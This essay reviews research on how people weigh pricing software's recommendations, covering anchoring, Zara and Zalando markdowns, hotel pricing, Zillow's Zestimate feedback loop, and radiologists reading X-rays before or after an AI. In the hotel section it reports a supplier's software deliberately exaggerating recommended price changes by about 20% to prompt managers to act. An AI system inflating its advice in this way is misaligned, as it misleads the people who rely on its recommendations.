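Even if managers give the software the right weight on average, they may still miss its worst mistakes. Suppose the software has recorded a bedroom that doesn't exist and recommends $2,900 for the $1,900 flat. A manager who gives it her usual weight of 0.8 will charge $2,700. If her own estimates are typically off by $200 and the software's by $100, the two will typically differ by about $224, so a gap of $1,000 should almost never happen by chance. It strongly suggests that one of them has made a different kind of mistake, and she should stop averaging and find out which.

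Many people don't seem to do this. In Love and colleagues' experiment, a constant weight, regardless of the size of the gap, best described the behavior of 77 of the 89 participants in at least one of the two phases with accurate recommendations. Participants still gave the first poor recommendation an average weight of 0.50 before any feedback had exposed it, compared with 0.59 for the recommendation before it. More worryingly, when Kovach and colleagues had 377 people judge whether faces in photographs were over 21, participants moved furthest towards the AI when they had been almost certain and it contradicted them. A manager who did the same would give way most on the flats where she was surest that the software was wrong.

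Reviewers who give the software the same weight every time also make poor use of what they know about a particular item. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to apply the same weight whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't, and this raised their errors by 20–61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. In a third, encouraging them to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked cut the error by 34%. A manager who knew that the software had no data on bus stops could accept its prices for most of the building and lower the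 price of the flat with a bus stop under its bedroom window.

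## The view that price setters hold too firmly to their own prices

On the third view, the manager holds too firmly to her own price. She thinks the flat is worth $1,900, or the last tenant paid that much, and a recommendation of $2,100 doesn't change her mind much. If the software is usually right, the building loses rent. Asking her to record $1,900 before she sees the recommendation could make things worse, because she would have her own price to defend. The evidence for this view comes mainly from company records, which show professionals ignoring recommendations on a large scale.

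### An old rule that outlasted the new software

The Spanish fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country decides every week how far to cut prices. Before Zara had pricing software, these managers worked from a report on sales and stock, which included how long the remaining stock would take to sell at the current rate. If that was longer than the time left in the sale, they usually cut the price. They also liked to merge groups of products into a single price, which left them with fewer prices to set.

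In 2008 Zara introduced software that recommends the markdowns it expects to bring in the most revenue, even if some stock stays unsold. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied what they did instead, using 374,366 observations from seven sales campaigns. In the winter 2010 campaign, the managers' decisions were as follows:

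| Decision | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, but the median decision was a 19.9% cut. Managers departed from the recommendation more often when the stock would take longer to sell. In own-store countries, each extra week raised the probability of a departure by 0.9 percentage points. When managers departed from the recommendation, they also tended to set fewer different prices than the software had recommended. Both patterns fit the old rule, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe them as status quo bias.

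Zara's managers held on to their method of working out prices, not to yesterday's price, which they often wanted to change when the software recommended keeping it. Had they recorded their own price before seeing the recommendation, they would only have written down what that method produced. The gap between their price and the software's would then have shown the difference between clearing stock and maximizing revenue, which Zara already knew about.

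Zara had some success with a change to the screen. In 2011 it began showing managers a measure of the revenue they had earned so far, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations, relative to own-store managers. The increase was largest, at 15.3 points, among the franchise managers who had previously followed the fewest recommendations. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But the result suggests that a manager's attachment to her own past numbers can also make her more likely to follow the software's recommendations, if the number she's trying to beat is last year's revenue.

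### Were the managers' prices worse?

Managers were wrong to ignore recommendations only if their own prices were worse. According to IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), Zara managers who more often departed from the software's advice earned less revenue. The paper itself plots each country's revenue measure against its adherence, with the revenue values hidden for confidentiality. This is a correlation across countries, and franchises may have sold less for reasons unrelated to their markdowns. The pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were good, although it covered only two countries.

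The online fashion retailer Zalando ran a more direct test, which Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. The software's price takes effect unless someone changes it. Category managers, who each specialize in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a deeper discount but can't raise a price. They propose the same discount for every country, whereas the software sets a separate one for each. Their changes covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

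In two experiments, the company let the managers' price changes through for some items and blocked them for others. It started cautiously. The researchers ranked the proposed changes by how the human price would affect the predicted profit margin, compared with the software's price, and the first experiment included only the bottom half. The second covered the whole assortment. The effects below are those of blocking the human changes. For the second experiment, they cover only the items that managers had chosen to reprice:

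| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | About 33,000 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Human changes blocked | Those with the worst predictions | All |
| Effect on prices | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | No significant effect |

The 237% change in the first experiment is weaker evidence against human judgment than it seems. When the researchers split the items into two groups by predicted quality, the expected profit without blocking was positive in one group and negative in the other. The total was probably small, so any percentage change would look large. The company had also picked the price changes it expected to do worst.

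In the second experiment, human price changes sometimes helped. Blocking the half of them with the better predictions reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to raise it, though not by a statistically significant amount. The two effects were 43 percentage points apart. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the managers knew about fashion trends that weren't in the software's data. Zalando also limits how far the software can change a price in a week, so a person might have to make a large cut when one is justified.

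Both experiments lasted about two weeks, which may be too short to capture the full cost of unsold clothes. Even if two weeks was long enough, Zalando's results don't support the claim that professionals' own prices are generally worse. They support allowing some human changes and blocking others, and the company's software could check each change using predicted profit margins.

### Yesterday's price in nine hotels

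The clearest case of managers sticking to an existing price comes from Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*. They studied nine hotels, most at resorts, that bought price recommendations from an outside company. The data cover about 14 months and contain 5.9 million observations, each giving the actual and recommended price on one day for a particular room and arrival date.

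Garcia and colleagues focused on about 2 million observations in which the hotel's price had started out equal to the recommendation. The recommendation changed about once every 7 days, and the hotel's price about once every 35. The chance that the manager would change the price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation hadn't moved since the last price change, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. When managers did change a price, they copied the exact recommendation about 84% of the time, and about 95% after a large move.

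The same managers therefore look obedient or stubborn depending on whether you count price changes or days. Most of their price changes copied the software's recommendation exactly, but on most days they left the old price in place while the recommended price moved away from it.

The researchers attribute this to the effort of setting a new price. In their model, a manager sees the current price and the recommendation, and she can leave the price alone without any effort. If she decides to think about it, it takes some attention to consider what she already knows about that room and date. She can then copy the recommendation with one click, or spend more effort working out a price and typing it in. Lost profit grows with the square of the pricing error, so small errors hardly matter and she waits until the gap looks large enough to be worth her time.

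The company that supplies the software doesn't bear the effort of changing prices. It advertises its clients' revenue gains, so it wants them to change prices more often and has a reason to exaggerate its recommendations. Suppose that a room costs €100, the software's data support a price of €106, and the manager ignores any gap smaller than €7. An honest recommendation of €106 leaves the price at €100, which is €6 too low. A recommendation of €107.20 gets her attention, and she copies it, so the price is only €1.20 too high.

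The managers in the model know roughly how much the software exaggerates and allow for it when they set a price themselves. This makes it hard for the company to stop exaggerating. A manager who is used to a 20% exaggeration would take an honest €106 to mean that the right price was €105, and she would be even less likely to act.

Garcia and colleagues estimate an exaggeration of about 20% across the nine hotels, with less than 10% at one hotel and at least 50% at another. They inferred these estimates from the managers' behavior because they had no access to the software's code. When managers typed in their own prices, those prices changed by an average of only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, as if the managers were discounting it. Managers who were attached to the old price might produce a similar figure. In the usual models of advice, extreme advice should have less influence,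 but these managers were more likely to copy a recommendation when it was further from the current price. This is the researchers' main argument against those models, and the pattern fits a shortage of time better than a distrust of software.

The researchers then estimated what full automation would achieve. They write the change in the best price as x + y + z, where x is what the software has found out, y is what the manager could recall with a little attention, and z is what she could learn with more work. Software that set prices honestly would get x right and miss the rest. Compared with never changing the price at all, it would leave this share of the loss from wrong prices:

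(σ_y² + σ_z²) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + σ_z²)

Each σ² is the variance of one part, which measures how much that part moves the best price. At the nine hotels, the remaining share was between 64% and 96%, so full automation would remove 4–36% of the loss. The existing arrangement removed only 1–3%, even before counting the managers' effort. About 80% of the gain from automation would come from changing prices more often. The rest would come equally from honest recommendations and from sparing managers the effort. These are simulations from a fitted model, and none of the hotels handed its pricing over to the software.

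At every hotel, the manager's potential information (y and z) explained more of the variation in the best price than the software's did. So the managers were losing money because they rarely had time to use their judgment, rather than because their judgment was poor. A price-first step would require that time at every price change.

### What price setters hold on to

Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025), in *Application of heuristics to revenue management systems override decision-making*, interviewed 20 hotel revenue managers and surveyed another 172 in 30 countries. Eleven of the 20 interviewees often worked from a reference number, such as a performance target or a past value. The other nine relied mostly on confidence in their own knowledge of the market.

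The managers with a reference number tended to change the software's inputs, such as its demand forecast, rather than the price it recommended. Some said that the software could learn from such changes, or that company policy encouraged them. One manager described adjusting the demand, checking whether the resulting price was "where I want it to be", and overriding it directly if it still wasn't. If the adjustment works, the manager is recorded as accepting the software's recommendation even though she steered it to her own number, so she could have a 100% acceptance rate without ever giving up her own price.

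In the survey, overconfidence was associated with worse hotel performance, while anchoring was associated with better performance among managers who thought their overrides were effective. But the managers rated their own overrides and hotels, so this is weak evidence about profits.

A made-up case in Mohammed and Denizci Guillet's *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills* (2025), a set of slides for the hotel trade, shows how hard it can be to tell whether such behavior is a bias. The software recommends $215 for a holiday weekend. Last year the hotel charged $249 and sold out, so the manager sets $245. The slides label this anchoring, and her price is 88% of the way from the software's price to last year's. But selling out at $249 is evidence of strong demand, and the slides also describe her reasoning as partly valid. She may well be right if the software doesn't take last year's bookings into account,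 but if it does, she is counting them twice.

In company records, a manager's own judgment is hard to separate from the price already in force. In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues (2024) had people choose a price from scratch. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played the host of a short-term rental. They learned that similar places had rented successfully at $110 to $170, chose a price, and then received a recommendation from a human or an AI advisor. The advisor told some to raise their price and others to lower it. In both cases, following the advice would have increased their expected revenue.

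Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to lower their price. The researchers attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A host who cuts her price gives up money she can see for a better chance of a booking, which is harder to picture. The students were somewhat more willing to follow the AI than the human advisor, even when it recommended a cut. Only about half asked for an explanation, and many who did still kept their first price.

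If property managers behave like these students, they will accept recommendations to raise the rent, including some that are too high, and resist recommendations to lower it. But Zara's managers erred in the opposite direction, cutting prices when the software recommended holding them. This may be because the students were looking at a nightly rate, while Zara's managers were looking at unsold clothes.

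Every student in the experiment recorded a price first. This makes the experiment the closest match here to the worry that recording a price entrenches it, but it also means we can't tell whether the students would have been more flexible otherwise. In laboratory studies, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, which suggests that they do hold on to a recorded estimate.

### Can an overridden price still be an anchored one?

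High override rates seem to count against the first view, since people who keep rejecting a number can't be very attached to it. In their slides, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet report an override rate of over 40% for hotel pricing software, a trade figure for which they give no source. They recommend a ceiling of 20% in *Enhancing Revenue Management System Performance through Human-Algorithm Interaction* (2024), a report for hotel executives, again without evidence for that number. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding more than 80% of its software's recommendations after a year, though these were about inventory rather than prices.

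Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that someone who overrides a recommendation may still have moved most of the way towards it, as the manager did when she went from $1,900 to $2,050. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that they can't see what price a Zara manager would have set without the recommendation. Based on their averages, own-store managers who departed from a recommendation ended up about 30% away from it. The recommendation didn't pull those managers all the way, but they might have been 40% away without it.

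The hotel data give the reply some direct support. The prices that managers typed in themselves would count as overrides, yet they moved by 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Some of that movement would have happened without the recommendation, because a manager who hears about a local festival will raise her prices anyway.

Override rates also depend on factors that have little to do with opinions of the price. *Hotel revenue-management forecasting* reports an experiment in which 57 experienced revenue managers received the same computer forecasts through different interfaces. Those with a slow computer and no chart made about half the volume of adjustments made by a group with a fast computer.

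So the reply succeeds, and override rates can't show that displayed prices have little influence. The hotels' long spells without a price change can't show it either, because managers saw the recommendations only when they logged in. A manager who ignored the software for a month had no displayed price to resist during that time.

A displayed recommendation and an old price can also influence the same person. A hotel manager may leave a room at €100 for a month because that was yesterday's price, and then copy the software's exaggerated recommendation of €107.20 without working out a price of her own. Hiding the recommendation until she has recorded her price would make that price independent of the software's, but perhaps not of yesterday's, which is probably on the same screen.

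## How far does a displayed price move human prices?

Researchers can't tell from company records how far the software's price moved a manager, so they use experiments and changes in the displayed price that are unrelated to the item. The best test is to show people a wrong price. If seeing the software's price makes people worse at checking it, they'll follow a wrong price even when they could have spotted the mistake. If following the software is mostly sound judgment, they'll follow it only as far as its record justifies, and they'll take more care when they have money to lose. If they hold too firmly to their own prices, they'll hardly change them.

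### One bedroom, three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built mistakes of this kind into their apartment-price experiments. The first had 1,250 participants and used apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Four groups saw a price from a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. A fifth group had no model. The regression explained 82% of the variation in prices, but it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom.

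Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price after each estimate. They then priced ten ordinary apartments and two odd ones: a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The odd apartments came last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. The order of accuracy reversed between the ordinary apartments and the real odd one:

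| | Ordinary apartments | One bedroom, two bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | The model's own price | People without the model |
| In between | People with the model | People with the model |
| Least accurate | People without the model | The model's own price |

People priced ordinary apartments more accurately with the model's help, although they would have done even better by copying its prices. On the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's price were less accurate than people who had no help. The three-bathroom apartment had no true price to compare with, but once again, people who saw the model's price gave higher estimates than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect this was anchoring.

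The displayed price still pulls people's estimates toward it when it is wrong. It is harder to say whether this is anchoring in the strict sense. Participants had seen the model's record on the practice apartments, and few of them probably knew much about Manhattan prices. Someone who sensibly gave the model the same weight every time would have made better estimates for the ordinary apartments and worse ones for the unusual apartments.

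Among the participants who had the model, some saw only its price, while others also saw how it reached that price, including the $350,000 per bathroom. Those who saw the workings stayed closer to the model's price on the three-bathroom apartment and were less accurate on the two-bathroom one, even though the extra information could have helped them catch the mistake. Greater trust in the model doesn't seem to explain this, because people who saw the workings of the simpler model didn't follow it significantly more closely on ordinary apartments. So something other than the information in the price affected how far people followed it. The researchers think that the extra figures distracted people from the odd layout.

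In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw the same apartments with prices divided by ten, to bring them closer to typical American home prices. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York's high prices doesn't explain them.

### What a warning changed

In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's price before seeing it, and their guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the model's workings guessed too low on the odd apartments, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the layout. That low guess may itself have been a helpful anchor.

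The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not include the guessing step. It used two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, one of 726 square feet and the other of 350. Half the participants saw a red message that pointed out this unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. Their prices for both apartments were further from the model's than those of participants who did not see the message. Among participants who did not see it, those shown the model's workings again stayed closer to the wrong price, but this difference more or less disappeared among those who saw the message.

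This suggests that the model's price swayed participants partly because they overlooked the layout. They could discount the price once something drew their attention to the layout, so it hadn't fixed their judgment as the strongest accounts of anchoring would imply. But everyone in this experiment saw a model, so the results can't show how much influence its price still had after the warning. The warning also nearly told people the answer, and it appeared only on apartments where the model was wrong. A real warning would sometimes appear for unusual apartments that were priced correctly, and it would miss ordinary-looking ones that were priced wrongly because of something the software had no data on, such as a bus stop under the bedroom window.

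These experiments date from 2018, and anyone who read the list of features could have seen the model's mistake. Newer software may make mistakes that are harder to spot. On the other hand, a professional would probably be suspicious of a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms straight away. Participants were paid a fixed sum of between $1.00 and $2.50, however accurate they were. The experiments therefore show that amateurs with no stake in being accurate will move their estimates partway towards a visibly wrong price, but they provide little evidence about people whose pay or reputation depends on the price.

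### When a wrong price costs money

In *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) had 107 people play competing sellers for ten rounds. In each round, three randomly grouped sellers chose prices between 10 and 100. The seller with the lowest price earned a profit equal to that price, and the other two earned nothing. Sellers received a bonus of 50 pence for every 100 units of profit. If your rivals charge 50, you want to charge 49, but then they want to charge 48. Only when everyone charges 10 does no seller gain by changing price.

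A third of the sellers saw no recommended price. The rest saw one that they believed came from an algorithm trained on past data, but it was a random number averaging 55, which was far too high to win. Some of these sellers received their own recommendation, while others received the same one as their rivals.

In the researchers' fitted model, sellers without advice started at about 31 and those with their own recommendation at about 37, a difference that was significant only in a one-sided test. The increase is 28% of the distance from 31 to 55, close to the 30% typical of laboratory studies of advice. Sellers who shared a recommendation started no higher than those without one.

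The effect didn't last, and by the end sellers with the inflated recommendations were charging less than sellers with none. Prices in the two groups with advice fell towards about 20 and 17, while the average without advice stayed at around 33. That average was high mainly because a few people kept setting very high prices, apparently hoping that their rivals would do the same.

Sellers didn't ignore the recommendation entirely, though. Those with their own recommendation priced above it only 3.6% of the time. Rebholz and colleagues shuffled the recommendations between rounds to estimate how often this would have happened if sellers had ignored them, and got 10.8%. For shared recommendations, the figures were 2.6% and 6.1%. The researchers describe the advice as a soft upper bound.

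A recommendation may therefore still limit prices after people have stopped believing it. A manager who has learned that the software's rents are usually too high may charge less than the $2,100 it recommends, but still hesitate to charge $2,200 for a flat that is worth it. This is speculation based on a game with a very different payoff, but it's a reason to look for rents that are too low as well as too high.

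Property managers probably wouldn't learn as quickly as these sellers did, because they get much slower feedback. The sellers found out after every round whether they had lost and what their rivals had charged.

### Anchoring or coordination?

A manager may also follow a recommended price because they expect competitors to follow theirs, which is not anchoring. Suppose our flat would let for $1,900 if every landlord in the area set rents independently, but the software recommends $2,100 for it and similarly high rents for all the flats nearby. If the other landlords accept, tenants have no cheaper option nearby, and the manager can get $2,100. The recommendation overestimates the competitive rent but becomes accurate because everyone follows it, so a manager who expects this and charges $2,100 hasn't misjudged the rent.

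Rebholz and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether their recommendations worked as anchors or as clues to what rivals would do. The soft upper bound fits either explanation. A seller might avoid pricing above the recommendation because it anchors her, or because she thinks her rivals will follow it and undercut her. If reasoning about rivals fully explained the effect, you'd expect it to be stronger when everyone shared the same recommendation, but the researchers found the opposite.

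In their second experiment, 129 people chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The market price fell as total output rose, so the sellers could all earn more if they all produced less. Sellers who received recommendations biased towards low output kept producing less and earned more than they could have under full competition. The comparison between the games is loose because they differ in several ways, such as the groups staying together in this one. Still, biased advice lost its influence only in the game where following it cost people money.

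*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of coordination. The study analyzed 966 people in fixed pairs, who used a dashboard to design pricing rules, such as matching the other seller's price after being undercut. The rules competed in five contests of 50 periods each, and participants could revise them between contests. Performance bonuses made up over 40% of the average payment.

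Some participants saw a written warning about price wars that encouraged them to think about long-run profit. The warning raised market prices, even though it gave advice about strategy rather than a price to anchor on. Prices rose most when the dashboard also offered a one-click strategy of starting at the maximum price of 10 and then copying the other seller. This effect persisted in the fifth contest. A chatbot that gave only neutral advice made no significant difference.

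The displayed price of 10 may have anchored some people's starting prices, but people also had a strong reason to choose it. Two sellers who both charged 10 could expect to earn 5 each per period, compared with 1 each at the minimum price of 2. Hillenbrand and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence about collusion.

How much of this applies to a professional reviewer depends on what she reviews. Someone checking a home valuation for a mortgage lender has no rivals to coordinate with, so if the valuation influences her too much, the cause must be something other than coordination. A landlord's pricing manager has rivals who may use the same software, so coordination is another possible reason why most final rents were close to RealPage's recommendations.

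### Zillow's estimates and home sellers

Much more money is at stake when people sell their homes. Zillow, an American property website, publishes an automated valuation called the Zestimate for 104 million homes. Sellers can look it up before choosing a listing price, and buyers see it below the listing price on the home's page.

Homes with high Zestimates also have high listing prices, since both depend on size and location. Both may also reflect factors that researchers can't observe, so a correlation doesn't show that one influenced the other. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, addressed this problem by using three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Each change gave most homes a new Zestimate within a short time, although the homes themselves hadn't changed.

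The researchers had copied the pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks. They first worked out how the Zestimate depended on a home's features, such as its floor area and age, before and after each change to the algorithm. If a new version gave more weight to garages, for example, homes with garages would get higher Zestimates, and the researchers could check whether their owners asked for more than owners of similar homes had shortly before. This isolates the effect of the Zestimate as long as sellers didn't also start to value garages more at the same time.

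Among about 17,000 homes listed in 2019, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the listing price by 0.73%. In the month or so on either side of each change, where the researchers' assumption is safest, the effect was 0.58%. For a given listing price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by just 0.08%. The sale-price estimate comes from only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, and it loses statistical significance if the June change is left out.

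On these figures, if a $500,000 home has a Zestimate that is $10,000 too high, the owner would ask for about $7,300 more, and a buyer facing that listing price would pay about $800 more because of the Zestimate. Any effect of the higher listing price on the sale price would be in addition to the $800.

The pull clearly persists when people have a lot of money at stake. But a listing price is more an opening offer than an estimate of value, and the seller can lower it later, so setting it 1% too high costs little. The Zestimate is also useful information, particularly for someone who sells a home once in ten years. It may even be useful when the seller doubts it, because she knows that buyers will see it too. Fu and colleagues measure how far sellers and buyers move their prices, but they can't tell how far they should have moved them.

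Sellers also differ from reviewers, because nobody asks them to catch Zillow's mistakes and a Zestimate that is too high suits them. But many choose the listing price with an estate agent, so professionals had probably looked at a good number of these prices. If so, their involvement didn't stop most of a change in the Zestimate from reaching the listing price.

### How influenced prices return to the software

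Displayed values can also affect the data the software learns from. Zillow's Zestimate is based largely on the prices of similar homes nearby. Suppose a home's Zestimate is too high, so the owner asks for more. Zillow takes the listing price into account and raises the Zestimate further. A buyer sees the new figure and pays slightly more, and the sale raises the Zestimates of similar homes, whose owners may be about to sell.

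Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, use changes to Zillow's algorithm and find that raising a home's Zestimate by $10,000 raises its expected sale price by about $1,500. They also find that when a home sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of around 25 similar homes go up by at least $2,000.

Fu and colleagues simulated the whole loop to see whether a mistake would last. They created 10,000 similar homes, each worth 100, and let a few come up for sale every week. In week 21 they raised all the Zestimates by an average of 20%. Listing prices jumped and sale prices rose a little. Both then fell back, and after about 60 weeks the mistake was gone.

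The error disappeared because each step passes on only part of it. If 70% of an error remains after each trip around the loop, a 20% error falls below 1% after nine trips. Errors also offset each other across homes, since some Zestimates are too high and others too low. When the simulated errors averaged zero, they had no significant effect on average prices.

The researchers looked for the same pattern after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Homes already on the market then sold for more than expected, relative to their listing prices, in some postal areas and for less in others. From May to August, listing prices were 4–5% higher in the first set of areas than in the second. After that, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant. This only loosely fits the simulation. The gap in Zestimates was still 4.0% at the end of the year,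 compared with 4.5% in July and August, though it had become harder to distinguish from chance. The pandemic was also a shock to buyers rather than an error in the software.

### Why one model predicts lasting error

Malik and Manzoor agree that an error in a single home's Zestimate fades, but they are concerned about how Zillow measures its accuracy. Nobody can observe a home's true value, so Zillow compares the Zestimate with the sale price, which the Zestimate has already influenced.

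In their model, buyers and sellers combine their own valuations with the Zestimate. Let α be their reliance on it, which works like the weight of advice. The average sale price is then

(1 − α) × true value + α × Zestimate

and the gap between the sale price and the Zestimate is only 1 − α times the real error. For a home worth $400,000 with a Zestimate of $440,000, leaving out random variation:

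| Reliance (α) | Sale price | Real error of the Zestimate | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.15 | $406,000 | $40,000 | $34,000 |
| 0.5 | $420,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $440,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

The more people rely on the Zestimate, the closer sale prices come to it and the more accurate it looks. Zillow publishes a range around each Zestimate, which narrows as the measured error falls. People take a narrower range as a sign of accuracy and rely on the Zestimate more, which reduces the measured error again. In the model, complete reliance is always a possible equilibrium. It is the only one if the software's errors are small enough compared with people's own, so the danger is greatest with software that was accurate to begin with. Under complete reliance, sale prices equal Zestimates and the measured error is zero, but neither prices nor Zestimates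 need closely reflect what buyers would otherwise have wanted.

Malik and Manzoor reach a different conclusion from Fu and colleagues mainly because they let reliance grow. Fu and colleagues' simulation fixes the strength of each link at the level measured in 2019, and because every strength is below one, errors must die out. That argument would no longer hold if reliance rose towards one.

So far there is little sign that people rely almost completely on displayed prices. Malik and Manzoor put average reliance at 15%. They find that reliance varies with the width of the published range, as their theory requires. They also point to June 2021, when Zillow widened its range from about 23% to 25% of the home's value even though its average error had fallen. That suggests the old range was too narrow, but it also shows Zillow correcting its overconfidence, which the model assumes does not happen.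 Lasting error looks like a real possibility in a market where people come to rely on software almost completely, and the simulation better describes American housing as the two studies found it.

Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market in March 2022 and 6.9% for other homes. Its estimates for homes on the market take the listing price into account, so the 1.9% partly reflects how closely they follow sellers' asking prices. Rental software could similarly look more accurate than it is if its supplier compared recommended rents with the rents that managers set after seeing them. A manager who used that figure to decide how much weight to give the software would give it too much.

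Malik and Manzoor consider several remedies for the overconfidence, all of which show the software's price to fewer buyers and sellers. They doubt a platform would adopt any of them, because it earns money from the attention its prices attract. A landlord or mortgage lender has no such reason to show its reviewers the software's price before they have estimated a price themselves.

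## Does recording a human price first change the final price?

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning price setters either to record a price before seeing the software's recommendation or to see the recommendation first, then comparing their final prices. None of the studies covered here did this with professionals. The evidence comes from amateurs pricing apartments, radiologists reading X-rays, and people predicting crime or the success of start-ups, so it applies only loosely to the manager with the $2,100 recommendation.

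The three views lead to different predictions. If seeing the software's price first makes people worse at checking it, those who record their own price first should catch more of its mistakes. If people weigh the software's price sensibly, the order shouldn't matter. If they hold too firmly to their own prices, recording one first should make them resist good recommendations as well as bad ones.

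### First prices for the New York apartments

In the third apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 1,000 people gave all their first prices before hearing about the model. Seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how well they corrected its inflated prices for the apartments with too many bathrooms, whereas it made people worse at this in the other three experiments. The researchers report that people who saw the workings corrected these mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. They suggest that people are more likely to notice an apartment's odd layout if they price it before seeing a screen full of model details. They recommend that practitioners try recording their own prediction first, but add that the idea still needs testing.

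It needs testing because other things changed between the experiments as well:

| | First experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Practice apartments | 10, with the model's prices | 3, without the model |
| On the screen during the final estimate | The person's guess at the model's price | The person's own first price |
| Times each person priced an apartment | Once | Twice |
| Payment | $2.50 | $1.50 |

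The practice apartments are probably the biggest problem. People in the first experiment had watched the model price ten apartments and had learned the actual price of each. People in the third had no such record, so they had less reason to trust the model when it overpriced the odd apartments. The number on the screen may matter too, since a person's own first price can be an anchor, like the model's. Removing the guess at the model's price wasn't enough to solve the problem in the fourth experiment, but the other differences remained. If the researchers had randomly assigned people to the two orders within one experiment and kept everything else the same, only the order could have explained a difference.

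A manager's first prices may also drift towards the software's with repeated use, as they did in the pilot for this experiment, though probably more slowly when the software doesn't show how it calculates its prices. A company could test for this drift by looking at flats where the software turned out to be wrong. If the manager's first prices have moved closer to the software's because she has learned more about the market, her mistakes should still differ from the software's. If she overprices the same flats as the software does, she has learned its mistakes too.

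### Radiologists who answered before or after the AI

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged it as present if the score was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own. The researchers balanced the groups on experience.

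The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the diagnosis-first group. The groups were right on 91% and 90% of findings, respectively, and the AI alone was right on 94%. These totals aren't very informative because only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have matched the AI on 89% of findings and been right on 93%. The groups differed more on the findings that the AI flagged. The AI-first group marked 71% of these as present, and the diagnosis-first group marked 65%.

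A more revealing comparison is between findings just below the 60% threshold and findings just above it. The table gives the share that radiologists marked as present:

| AI's confidence | AI first | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The radiologists could see the score, and a score of 61% is barely stronger evidence than 59%, so the flag added almost no information. Both groups still marked many more findings above the threshold than below it. But the diagnosis-first group had made nearly all its diagnoses before seeing any flags, so most of its increase must come from the X-rays themselves. The increase was 13 percentage points larger in the AI-first group. That difference is probably close to anchoring in the strict sense, because the information in the AI's answer can't explain it. The red triangle on each flag may also have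 drawn the radiologists' attention to findings they would otherwise have overlooked.

The effect almost disappeared for findings that needed urgent treatment. When the AI flagged one of these, the AI-first group marked it as present 67% of the time and the diagnosis-first group 65%. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may have checked more carefully themselves when a mistake could kill the animal.

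To see whether either order gave a better check, we can look at how often radiologists rejected the AI's answers. These figures cover the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree most:

| | AI first | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 62% | 66% |
| Right AI answers rejected | 4% | 6% |

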